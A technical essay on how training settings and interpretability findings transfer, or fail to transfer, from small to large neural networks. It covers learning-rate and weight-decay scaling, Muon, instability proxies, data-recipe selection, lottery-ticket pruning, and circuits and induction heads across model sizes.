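‖W‖² = ηN/(2λ), which gives ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ = √(2ηλ)

Once the weights have settled, the relative update depends only on the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. Under muP, making the model m times wider divides η by m, so the relative update falls by a factor of √m if λ stays the same. Multiplying λ by m, known as independent weight decay, keeps the product and the relative update the same.

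Kosson and colleagues found that the best learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with a fixed λ, in models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. A fixed λ follows muP's theory more closely, so its poor transfer is evidence that the theory does not describe all of training. Under independent weight decay, muP's main remaining benefit was to keep early updates small, much like a gradual learning rate warmup. Adding an exponential warmup could replace most of this benefit, although training was slightly less stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warmup did not work as well.

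"Weight decay 0.1" does not fully describe a setting. PyTorch's AdamW multiplies the weight decay coefficient by the learning rate, while "Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization", the paper that introduced AdamW, recommends keeping the two separate. Copying the number between programs that differ in this way changes the intervention even if the model stays the same size.

Kalra and Barkeshli give weight decay a smaller role. Their more stable versions transferred well without any, and adding it didn't fix the unstable ones. When they increased the data in proportion to model size, errors in the learning rate mattered less in wider models, but strong weight decay largely removed this advantage. The two studies could both be correct, because they tested different things. Kalra and Barkeshli always divided the hidden layers' learning rate by n and looked at what else mattered, whereas Kosson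 and colleagues examined whether dividing by n was right in the first place.

### Another architecture, another exponent

The normalized transformer, nGPT, repeatedly rescales its weights and activations to a fixed length and needs no weight decay, but its best learning rate shifts with width. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) tried to correct this by measuring how well updates align with activations. If a layer's output changes by about ηnᵃ per step, where η is the learning rate and n is the width, then a is 1 for full alignment and 1/2 for random alignment. They found that a was high at the start of training and settled at about 0.5 to 0.6. Their average, which gave more weight to the steps where the loss fell most, was roughly 3/4, so they scaled the hidden layers' learning rate as n^(−3/4).

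For a model five times as wide, muP divides the learning rate by 5 and the new rule divides it by 3.3. In models from 0.26 to 3.22 billion parameters, the best base learning rate stayed almost constant under the new rule and drifted slightly under muP. Shigida and colleagues treat the new rule as a correction to muP rather than a refutation. They concede that weighting the steps by the fall in loss is not obviously right, so the exponent 3/4 is partly a fit to nGPT. Reusing it for an ordinary transformer without testing would be risky.

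They also found that the best learning rate falls as training gets longer, roughly as the number of tokens to the power −1/3, although two theoretical analyses had predicted −1/2. Under their rules, a model four times as wide, with 16 times the parameters and 16 times the data, needs a hidden-layer learning rate 4^(3/4) × 16^(1/3) ≈ 7 times lower. A researcher who corrects only for width would set it 2.5 times too high, because the factor of 16^(1/3) comes from the longer training.

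Another approach is to control the relative update directly. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) describes a method that fixes the length of the weight vectors, so the learning rate sets how far they turn. With this method, the best learning rate hardly changed as models grew wider or deeper from a base of 181 million parameters. The relative update in training seems to play a similar role to relative strength in steering.

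### How Muon's updates came to match Adam's

Muon, one of the newer optimizers, needed a similar correction. For each weight matrix, it replaces the accumulated gradient with a nearby matrix whose singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions, all equal 1. A matrix with A rows and B columns has min(A, B) singular values, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all A·B entries. The root-mean-square size of an entry is therefore

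√(min(A, B)/(A·B)) = 1/√max(A, B)

This is 0.031 for a square matrix of width 1,024 and 0.016 for one of width 4,096. Before multiplication by the learning rate, AdamW's updates usually have a typical size of 0.2 to 0.4, whatever the matrix's shape.

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI (2025) argue that Muon's updates become too small in large matrices and too large in small ones. They multiply each update to an A×B matrix by 0.2·√max(A, B), which brings its typical size to 0.2 whatever the matrix's dimensions. They report that Muon can then use the learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW.

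Liu and colleagues also had to add weight decay, which the original Muon lacked. Muon's advantage over AdamW had shrunk in larger models trained on more tokens, and they noticed that the weights and layer outputs kept growing, beyond the range that the 16-bit number format represents precisely. To test whether weight decay helped, they trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Muon learned faster at first without weight decay, but Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than both the original Muon and AdamW. The 100 billion tokens were about five times the amount usually recommended for a model of that size, so Muon's shrinking advantage may have had more to do with long training than with large models.

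Their estimate that Muon needs only about half of AdamW's compute implies a roughly 2-fold speedup, well above the 1.4-fold speedup that Wen and colleagues found against a well-tuned baseline, but the rescaling makes sense either way. Still, two optimizers whose updates are typically the same size can have different best learning rates. In *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), the best learning rates for the rescaled Muon were higher than those for AdamW in both models tested. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that the rescaled Muon's best learning rate still shifted when width and depth grew together under the standard parametrization, while a muP-style version kept it roughly constant. A researcher can use AdamW's learning rate as a starting point for Muon, but should try other values before concluding that Muon doesn't help.

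### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

Large models sometimes fail to train with settings that worked in small ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced two of these failures in small transformers by raising the learning rate.

The first failure happens in the attention heads. Each head scores earlier tokens by multiplying two vectors, the query and the key, and converts the scores into weights. If the scores grow too large, the head puts nearly all its weight on a single token and training breaks down. Other researchers had reported this in a vision model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues found it in much smaller models at high learning rates, and it began at lower learning rates as the models grew. Normalizing the queries and keys before multiplying them, which had fixed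 the problem in the large model, also worked in the small ones. With this change, they could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3.

In the second failure, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens drift to very negative values late in training. Wortsman and colleagues produced this drift in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. A small penalty on the drift, which other researchers had already used to prevent it in large models, also prevented it in the small one.

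To compare models of different sizes, they defined learning-rate sensitivity as

S = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

where ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ the loss before training, and ℓ* the best loss in the sweep. The learning rates ranged from 0.0003 to 0.3. Normalizing the queries and keys made S much smaller at each size, although it still rose as the models grew. In a similar comparison, muP kept the best learning rate constant but did not reduce S. A method can therefore predict the right setting for a large model without making that model more tolerant of a wrong one.

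They also used the small models to predict a failure. Every run whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 had failed. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained one, and it exceeded the threshold and failed. They then forced the attention scores in a 10-million-parameter model to different sizes. Its loss got worse at around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention or MLP layers. This is good evidence that the attention scores are the mediator, because the researchers changed them directly while keeping the model small.

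Some settings become more disruptive with scale even when their values stay the same. Adam adds a constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, to the number by which it divides the gradient. If a gradient is no larger than ε, the constant cuts the update at least in half. In experiments where gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3. The default has almost no effect in smaller models with larger gradients, so a researcher could easily overlook it.

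These experiments cover instabilities that develop slowly, not sudden spikes in the loss. Each of the two failures they reproduced had the same remedy in small and large models, but the learning rate at which it appeared depended on model size. A researcher who tested the remedies only in small models at ordinary learning rates might have seen no benefit and discarded them.

### Choosing training data with small models

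AI companies also use small models to choose training data. They train one small model on each candidate dataset, or recipe, usually with identical settings, and then train the large model on the recipe that gives the best result. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, December 2025) argues that using identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair. Different recipes need different learning rates, and the team that trains the large model will normally tune the settings for the recipe it receives.

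One study compared 23 training-data recipes that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. It used more than 20,000 training runs, with models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and tuned the larger models separately for each recipe. When the small models used standard learning rates, the rank correlation between their results and those of a tuned GPT-2 Large was below 0.75. With learning rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models tested. A team that ranked the recipes using small models at the standard rates, then tried only the top few in the large model, could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

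In one experiment, a small change in learning rate reversed which of two datasets produced the better model. Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on either DCLM, a web dataset, or a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. The original did better at the lower of two typical learning rates, and the stricter version did better at the higher one.

They explain such reversals by approximating the effect of a single training step on the validation loss:

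Δℓ ≈ −η·(g_val · g) + (η²/2)·gᵀHg

Here g is the gradient on the recipe's data, g_val is the gradient on the validation text, and H is the curvature of the validation loss. At a very low learning rate the first term dominates, and the best recipe is the one whose gradient points most directly towards better predictions on the validation text. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate and can reverse the ranking of recipes at ordinary rates.

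Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. In GPT-2 Small, the loss at such a rate closely tracked the loss after full tuning, so it can replace a separate sweep for each recipe. Much of the apparent disagreement between model sizes therefore came from the small models' learning rate.

The theory behind the remedy is weaker than the experiments. The approximation covers one step, and the formal proof applies to a much simpler kind of model. The experiments stop at 1 billion parameters and use each piece of text only once. Because the small model learns so slowly, the method might rank data too low if the benefits appear late in training. The method ranks recipes but doesn't predict how much better one will be than another. It would make little sense for comparing optimizers or warmup schedules, because their effects depend directly on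 the learning rate.

### Sweep at both sizes

Using the same learning rate for every optimizer can distort a trend with model size, as the shared settings did in Xin's experiments. Si, Zhang and Shen (2025), in *AdaMuon*, trained GPT-2 models of four sizes this way. At a learning rate of 0.0006, Muon reached AdamW's validation loss with 22% fewer tokens in the smallest model and 28% fewer in the largest. At 0.001, the savings were 25% and 44%. But AdamW had repeated loss spikes in the largest model at 0.001, so much of the apparent growth in savings with size probably came from a learning rate too high for AdamW.

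A trend is harder to interpret when only one setting is tested. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) compares constant weight decay in Muon with a version that weakens, like the one Xin tested. With the same settings for both, the weakening version's advantage generally grew with model size, and at 930 million parameters it reached the same loss in about 30% fewer steps. The trend could be a real effect of size, or the shared settings could suit constant weight decay less and less as models grow.

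If the researcher instead tunes the learning rate with and without the intervention at both sizes, the gain at size N is

G(N) = min over η of L_base(N, η) − min over η of L_int(N, η)

where L_base is the final loss without the intervention and L_int the final loss with it. If the gain vanishes in the large model at the copied learning rate but G stays about the same, the learning rate was the problem. If G itself shrinks, there may be a real difference between the sizes, provided that no other setting is badly off. Weight decay is the first to check, because late in training the relative update depends on its product with the learning rate.

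Sometimes the learning rate is itself the intervention, as when a researcher raises it to suppress a behaviour. It then makes more sense to plot the behaviour against the learning rate divided by the best learning rate for that model. If the curves for the two model sizes coincide, the intervention has transferred, even though the raw learning rates differ.

A full sweep of a large model can be too expensive, but a few runs may be enough. Kalra and Barkeshli approximate the loss near its minimum as

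L(η) ≈ L* + ½H·(log₂η − log₂η*)²

where η* is the best learning rate, L* the loss there, and H now the curvature of this curve. If H is 0.02, a learning rate that is off by a factor of two raises the loss by 0.01, which would completely hide an intervention's gain of 0.01. Being off by a factor of four costs four times as much. Three runs at learning rates a factor of two apart are enough to fit this curve, and muP or a trend from smaller models can suggest the middle one. If the lowest loss is at either end of the range, the researcher needs to extend the sweep. Well above η* the approximation fails because training becomes unstable.

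If even three large runs are too many, it still helps to record the relative updates and relative changes in layer outputs throughout training in both models. Comparing them only at the start would have missed the problem Kosson and colleagues found, because it appeared after the alignment had faded. If these measurements differ greatly between the two sizes, the researcher should correct the setting before looking for a change in mechanism.

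## A diagnosed case: pruning image networks

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers largely explained one failed transfer in pruning, which means deleting weights from a neural network. They suspected the learning rate early on, and it turned out to be part of the cause. The networks classified images, and most were small enough to retrain thousands of times.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Researchers had long been able to delete 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But when they gave the remaining network new random weights and retrained it, it usually did worse than the full network. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that the new random weights were the problem. They hypothesized that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps,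 provided it starts from the initial weights it had in the full network.

Let W₀ be the initial weights and m a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights to keep. The hypothesis says that for some m with few ones, the network m ⊙ W₀ (each weight multiplied by its mask entry) trains as well as W₀. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because it had drawn lucky initial weights. They searched for tickets by iterative magnitude pruning:

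1. Initialize the network at random and save W₀.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in W₀.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough.

After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, so getting down to 3.5% takes 15 rounds. The procedure finds a ticket only after training, so it saves no compute.

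It worked well in LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights, LeNet reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network, and it matched the full network's accuracy until only about 3.6% of the weights remained. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new initial weights, and accuracy began to fall when 21% of the weights remained. They got similar results in three networks with two to six convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

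### Failure in deeper networks

Frankle and Carbin reported the first failures themselves. At the standard learning rate of 0.1, they found no winning tickets in VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, or in ResNet-20 (which they mistakenly called ResNet-18). The pruned networks did no better with their original starting weights than with new random ones.

The number of weights can't explain this. ResNet-20 has about 270,000, almost the same number as LeNet and far fewer than the three convolutional networks that had worked on the same photographs. The comparison happens to control for size, though imperfectly, because ResNet-20 is deeper than those networks and Frankle and Carbin trained it with a different optimizer and learning rate.

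Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, then tried the procedure on harder tasks, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and a transformer that translates English into German. They deleted between 50% and 98% of the weights, repeated each experiment several times, and never matched the accuracy of networks pruned gradually during training. A ResNet-50 that gradually lost 80% of its weights over a somewhat longer training run scored 76.5%, against 76.7% for the full network. So a fifth of the weights was enough for a good solution, and the difficulty was reaching it from the start. Gale and colleagues thought the likely reason was the complexity of the tasks and the size of the models, and presented their results as strong counterexamples to the hypothesis.

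*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) attributed the failure to the learning rate. It compared the original initial weights with new random ones in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, with 80% of the weights deleted. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original weights gave 90.9% accuracy and the random ones 89.7%. At 0.1, the two were practically equal, at 91.8% and 91.7%. The original weights therefore helped only at the learning rate that made both versions less accurate. The paper suggests that with such small steps, the trained weights may stay close to their initial values. Frankle and Carbin had evidence against this for their own tickets, whose weights moved further during training than the other weights.

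Frankle and Carbin also found a partial fix. In VGG-19, they raised the learning rate gradually from zero to 0.1 over the first 10,000 of about 112,000 steps, which let them find winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights. Training still ran at 0.1 for roughly 46,000 steps after this warmup, so the high rate could only have been a problem early in training. Warmup wasn't enough for ResNet-20 at 0.1, and they had to lower the peak rate to 0.03. They could not say why warmup was necessary.

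In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) called these fixes brittle and instead changed the point in training to which they reset the weights. They trained the full network for k steps, saved the weights, and reset the surviving weights to those saved values after each round of pruning, a method they called *rewinding*. With the standard training settings, it worked from step 100 in VGG-19 and step 500 in ResNet-20. On ImageNet, rewinding to a point 4.4% of the way through training let them delete 70% of ResNet-50's weights without losing accuracy.

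Rewinding gives the subnetwork a head start, which may explain this result. If k is the last step, rewinding is just ordinary pruning after training, which was already known to work. To show that the timing mattered for a reason beyond the head start, the researchers needed to measure something other than the subnetwork's final accuracy.

### Two copies and a straight line

The 2019 study measured how far apart the weights of two copies of a subnetwork ended up after training on the same data in different orders. Distance is a rough measure, since two distant sets of weights can lie in the same broad region of low error. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues replaced this measure with a test they called instability analysis.

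They took a network at step k, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random data orders and image distortions. Call the final weights W₁ and W₂. They then measured the error E of the networks on the straight line between them, and defined

instability = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

with α running from 0 to 1 in 30 evenly spaced values. If the error stays flat along the line, the copies have *linear mode connectivity*, and the outcome of training was in this sense already decided at step k. If the error rises in between, the order of the data still determined which solution the network reached. They counted an instability below 2 percentage points as stable and averaged over nine pairs of copies.

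Among the full networks, only LeNet was stable from the start. In the others, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing when the copies separated at step 0. All of them became stable later, and their pruned subnetworks did so at the same time or earlier.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy lost by subnetwork reset to step 0 (points) | Subnetwork stable from | Full network stable from |
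|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0.1 | step 0 | step 0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | step 500 (0.8% of training) | step 2,000 (3%) |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.4 | epoch 5 (5.5%) | epoch 18 (20%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 2.4 | epoch 6 (3.5%) | epoch 28 (16%) |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

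The subnetworks became stable and matched the full network's accuracy at nearly the same rewinding points. This also held for the earlier repairs. With a lower learning rate or warmup, the subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were stable at step 0 and lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy there.

Two controls make this more convincing. Copies made later have less time left to drift apart, which could make them look more stable. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the full ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every pair of copies a complete training run, and the instability was the same. The second control, rewinding subnetworks with randomly chosen masks, showed that rewinding helps only if the mask is a good one. These subnetworks had the same head start, but outside LeNet they never became stable or matched the full network at the sparsities in the main experiment.

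### What the test settled

The procedure had to reset the weights to their values from a different point in training for each network. Step 0 worked for LeNet because LeNet is stable from the beginning, but the same setting was about five epochs too early for ResNet-50. The failure on ImageNet was therefore not evidence that large networks lack small trainable subnetworks. The learning-rate explanation was also partly right, because starting with a lower learning rate makes the subnetworks stable sooner.

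It is less clear that stability causes the success. The 2019 study had already rewound most of these networks, so the 2020 test explained known results more than it predicted new ones. Lowering the learning rate, warming it up and rewinding all changed stability and accuracy together, but each also changes other things, and nobody altered stability alone. The link also depends on how many weights remain. In VGG-16, iterative pruning beats random pruning once fewer than 16.8% of the weights remain, but subnetworks become stable and accurate at the same step only between 6.9% and 1.5%. Even so, stability became the accepted explanation for why rewinding works, and *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021), a critical re-examination of the field, repeats it.

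The original claim about initialization held up less well. After 500 steps, a network's weights are no longer a lucky random draw, and Frankle and colleagues stopped using the term "winning ticket" for rewound subnetworks. In the deeper networks, at standard settings, they found no benefit from the initial weights. This finding doesn't strictly refute the hypothesis, which says only that a good subnetwork exists. Iterative pruning is one way to search for that subnetwork and may have missed it.

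Later researchers moved further from the initial weights. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes one variant that never resets the weights and only restarts the learning-rate schedule after each round of pruning. The paper itself argues that a ticket needs to preserve the signs of its weights, a much weaker requirement than preserving their exact initial values.

We also don't know why stability arrives when it does. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of ResNet-20 on the same data in the same order, after slightly changing the weights of one. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a large barrier between the trained copies. Small changes made just 0.5% of the way through training led to much lower barriers. Early instability is therefore a property of the network and its training procedure, and randomness in the data only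 reveals it. Longer warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all reduced the instability, while the Adam optimizer and weight decay increased it. Combining longer warmup with a wide, shallow network still did not remove the instability at the start.

### Language models

Stability doesn't always increase with training in language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of five tasks, the version with the most pre-training was the least stable. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned the newer OLMo on mathematics problems. These experiments didn't involve pruning, but they suggest that a later rewinding point may not be safer.

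The straight-line test has also become harder to interpret. A network computes the same function if its neurons swap places along with their connections, so two equivalent networks can have a high barrier between them. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes a method that learns to undo such differences. With it, even independently trained language models of up to about a billion parameters could be joined by a line of low loss. Kwok and colleagues had tried a simpler alignment on their diverging copies of ResNet-20, but it didn't lower the barriers, so they concluded that the copies probably differed in function. That check would be worth repeating with the newer method.

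Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) use the lottery vocabulary for a different claim in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, updating a random 1% of the weights and freezing the rest. Nearly all of 20 random masks matched or beat full training, although any two shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights. Performance fell sharply once the trainable share was cut to about 0.01%. These results show that fine-tuning can reach a good result by updating many different sets of weights. They don't show that the chosen 1% could do anything alone, because the model still used the frozen weights. The masked runs used learning rates at least a hundred times higher than full training did, and at the ordinary rate the method might well have looked like a failure.

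*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning already concentrates its changes in a small subnetwork. Training only that subnetwork produces nearly the same weights as training the full model. This work also starts from a pre-trained model, whereas the original hypothesis was about random initial weights.

Pruning during or after pre-training is closer to the original question. In one experiment, *Small LLMs* (2026) pre-trained a model on 200 billion tokens, removed layers to halve its size, and retrained it on 50 billion more, reaching a loss of 2.54. A model of the smaller size trained from scratch reached 2.64 with 50 billion tokens and 2.49 with 250 billion. Pruning was therefore useful when the large model already existed, but training the smaller model from scratch was slightly better for the same total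 number of tokens. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* had found much the same in image networks when it removed whole structures instead of single weights.

*The Journey Matters* (2025) pruned language models during pre-training and found that their final loss depended on their average number of parameters over the run. In four comparisons, pruned and unpruned models with the same average parameter count, trained on the same number of tokens, ended at similar losses. A winning ticket would be an exception to this pattern, because it would be small from the first step and still match the full model. The comparisons did not include a search for winning tickets, so language models may still contain them, but the results give little reason to expect ordinary pruning to produce them.

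## When the mechanism changes with scale

If an intervention works in every retrained small model but fails in the large one at every strength and layer, the large model may produce the behaviour by a different mechanism. This can mean several things. The large model may run the same algorithm in different components. It may contain the same mechanisms as the small model but depend on them to different degrees. Or one model may have a mechanism or feature that the other lacks.

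These changes cause different interventions to fail. If only the components differ, removing the particular head identified in the small model fails, but a new search in the large model will find the heads that now perform the same function. If the balance between mechanisms has shifted, the search still finds the original mechanism, but intervening on it has less effect because other mechanisms now produce most of the behavior. If the large model lacks the mechanism, the search finds nothing to act on. Interventions that were harmless in the small model, such as rounding activations to save memory, can also fail in the large one because of a feature that matters only there.

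### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in the Pythia models on four tasks. In the best-studied task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the other three, it has to give a year for a war's end that is later than the year the war began, match "he" or "she" to a name, and make a verb agree with its subject. The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and at 154 points during training.

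On the name task, every model from 160 million parameters up used largely the same three steps. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice. A second group uses this to direct the name-mover heads away from the repeated name, and the name-mover heads then copy the other name into the prediction. Tigges and colleagues scored each step by ablation, dividing the effect of removing the expected heads by the effect of removing everything that could feed into that step. Most scores were above 50%, and those for the heads that act directly on the prediction were above 70%.

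The heads that carried out the algorithm kept changing during training, even within one model. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the algorithm stayed the same. An intervention that targeted this head would have failed later in the same training run, even though the model's size stayed the same.

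Circuits also had more components in larger models, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Ablating the five most important heads therefore tends to remove a smaller part of the circuit in a larger model. However, *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that the design of the attention layers predicts circuit concentration better than model size does.

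These results favour recipes over fixed objects, but they come from an easy case. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and all the models except the smallest ended up performing about equally well on them. If behaviour doesn't change with size, there is little reason to expect the mechanism to change. A score of 50% also means that components outside the explanation account for half of a step's effect. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may show other trends, and that all their models belong to one family.

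Researchers may be able to predict where a circuit will be in the larger model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method that learns which components of two models correspond, then uses importance scores from the smaller model to choose a circuit in the larger one. The method worked best from the 1-billion- to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, and less well for larger gaps in size and for Qwen2.5. Sometimes the predicted circuit was more faithful than one found directly in the larger model. If a predicted circuit fails, the mapping could be at fault, as with mapped steering vectors, so the researcher needs a circuit found directly in the larger model for comparison.

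### Searching the large model afresh

In *independent rediscovery*, the researcher looks for the mechanism in the large model without relying on the one found in the small model, then compares the two. This reduces the risk of finding a familiar mechanism just because the researcher was looking for it. It is also the only option when the small model can't perform the task.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, encountered this in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family of language models. On multiple-choice exam questions with four options, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the correct letter 68% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 26%, about chance. The smaller model did slightly better (32%) when they scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. Only the 70-billion model beat chance on an artificial test that required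 no knowledge, just giving the letter of a specified option, so anyone studying the 7-billion model would have found no mechanism for choosing letters.

The large model has 80 layers with 64 attention heads and one MLP each, 5,200 components in all. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter. Just 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they replaced the outputs of these 45 with those produced on a question with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter. Researchers already used these methods on small models, and they worked on the large one with little alteration.

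Explaining what these components compute was harder. Lieberum and colleagues focused on what they called correct-letter heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it into the output. Each head compares a query vector from the end of the prompt with a key vector at each label. They could compress these queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance, and they first guessed that these dimensions encode an item's position in a list.

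To test that, they changed the labels. With random capital letters instead of A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did the task poorly and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The dimensions therefore partly encode list position and partly the letters themselves. An intervention based on the simpler explanation might work well on ordinary exam questions but fail on numbered ones.

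We also can't conclude that choosing letters requires 70 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues think the skill appears only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the skill is hard for networks to learn. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more of them might well have it.

A procedure for finding a mechanism can also be repeated across model families. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every example sum is one too high and the model has to continue the pattern. It identifies a mechanism with three groups of heads, then repeats the search in three other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. All three groups appeared in each model, though one was weaker in Mistral. This is a same-size control, so it doesn't show what happens in a model ten times larger.

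### Induction heads in small and large models

Many behaviours have several mechanisms at once. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* lists examples from factual recall, the name task and balancing parentheses in code. How much each mechanism contributes can change with model size, even if all of them remain. The best evidence for this concerns *in-context learning*, in which a model uses information in its prompt without any change to its weights.

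Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They defined an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token. They measured in-context learning by how much the model's loss drops between the 50th token of a text and the 500th, since the drop is larger when a model gains more from context.

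In small models, the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is causal. Induction heads rely on heads in an earlier layer that attend to the preceding token, so they can't form in a one-layer transformer, and one-layer transformers hardly learn from context. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each position also carried information about the preceding token. The one-layer model then learned from context, and deeper models did so earlier in training than before. Ablation gave even stronger results. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs removed almost all in-context learning.

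"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its largest models and relies on timing instead. In models of many sizes, induction heads formed early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. The paper rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large ones. It extends the claim to large models partly because the measurements changed smoothly with size, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same.

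### Function-vector heads take over

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the continuity argument on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*. The average output of function-vector heads on a task's example prompts can make a model perform that task even when its prompt contains no useful examples.

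To find induction heads, they fed each model 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how much of its attention each head paid to the token that induction would predict. To find function-vector heads, they gave the model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed what to do. They then replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer y:

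score = p(y | shuffled prompt, average output restored) − p(y | shuffled prompt)

The top 2% of heads on each measure hardly overlapped, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But function-vector heads typically scored higher for induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector measure. A researcher who ablates heads in order of their induction score will therefore soon remove function-vector heads too.

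When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating either kind of head had similar effects. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it considerably, and this gap widened with model size.

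Suppose a researcher wants to stop a model from picking up a harmful task from examples in its prompt, and finds that removing the induction heads helps in a small model. In a model of several billion parameters, the researcher could still find and remove induction heads, but doing so would have little effect. Checking whether the heads exist would not reveal this problem in advance, because the highest induction scores are similar at every size and function-vector scores show no clear trend with size. The change is visible only when the heads are ablated.

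Which heads matter depends on the measure as well as the model's size. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which compares the loss at different positions, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in the larger models, though less so as size increased. In the smallest models, neither kind mattered much more than random heads, which fits poorly with the ablations from 2022. Exclusion may explain some of that difference. An intervention on induction heads could therefore appear to transfer on one measure of in-context learning and fail on the other.

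The size trend is also harder to interpret than it seems, partly because the models differ in architecture as well as size. Pythia's 410-million model has 384 heads in 24 layers, while its 1-billion model has 128 much wider heads in 16 layers. The top 2% of heads is one head in the smallest model and about 20 in the largest. A weak ablation effect could also mean that other components compensated for the missing heads. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of all heads, so spare induction heads are an unlikely explanation, but they didn't test for other kinds of compensation.

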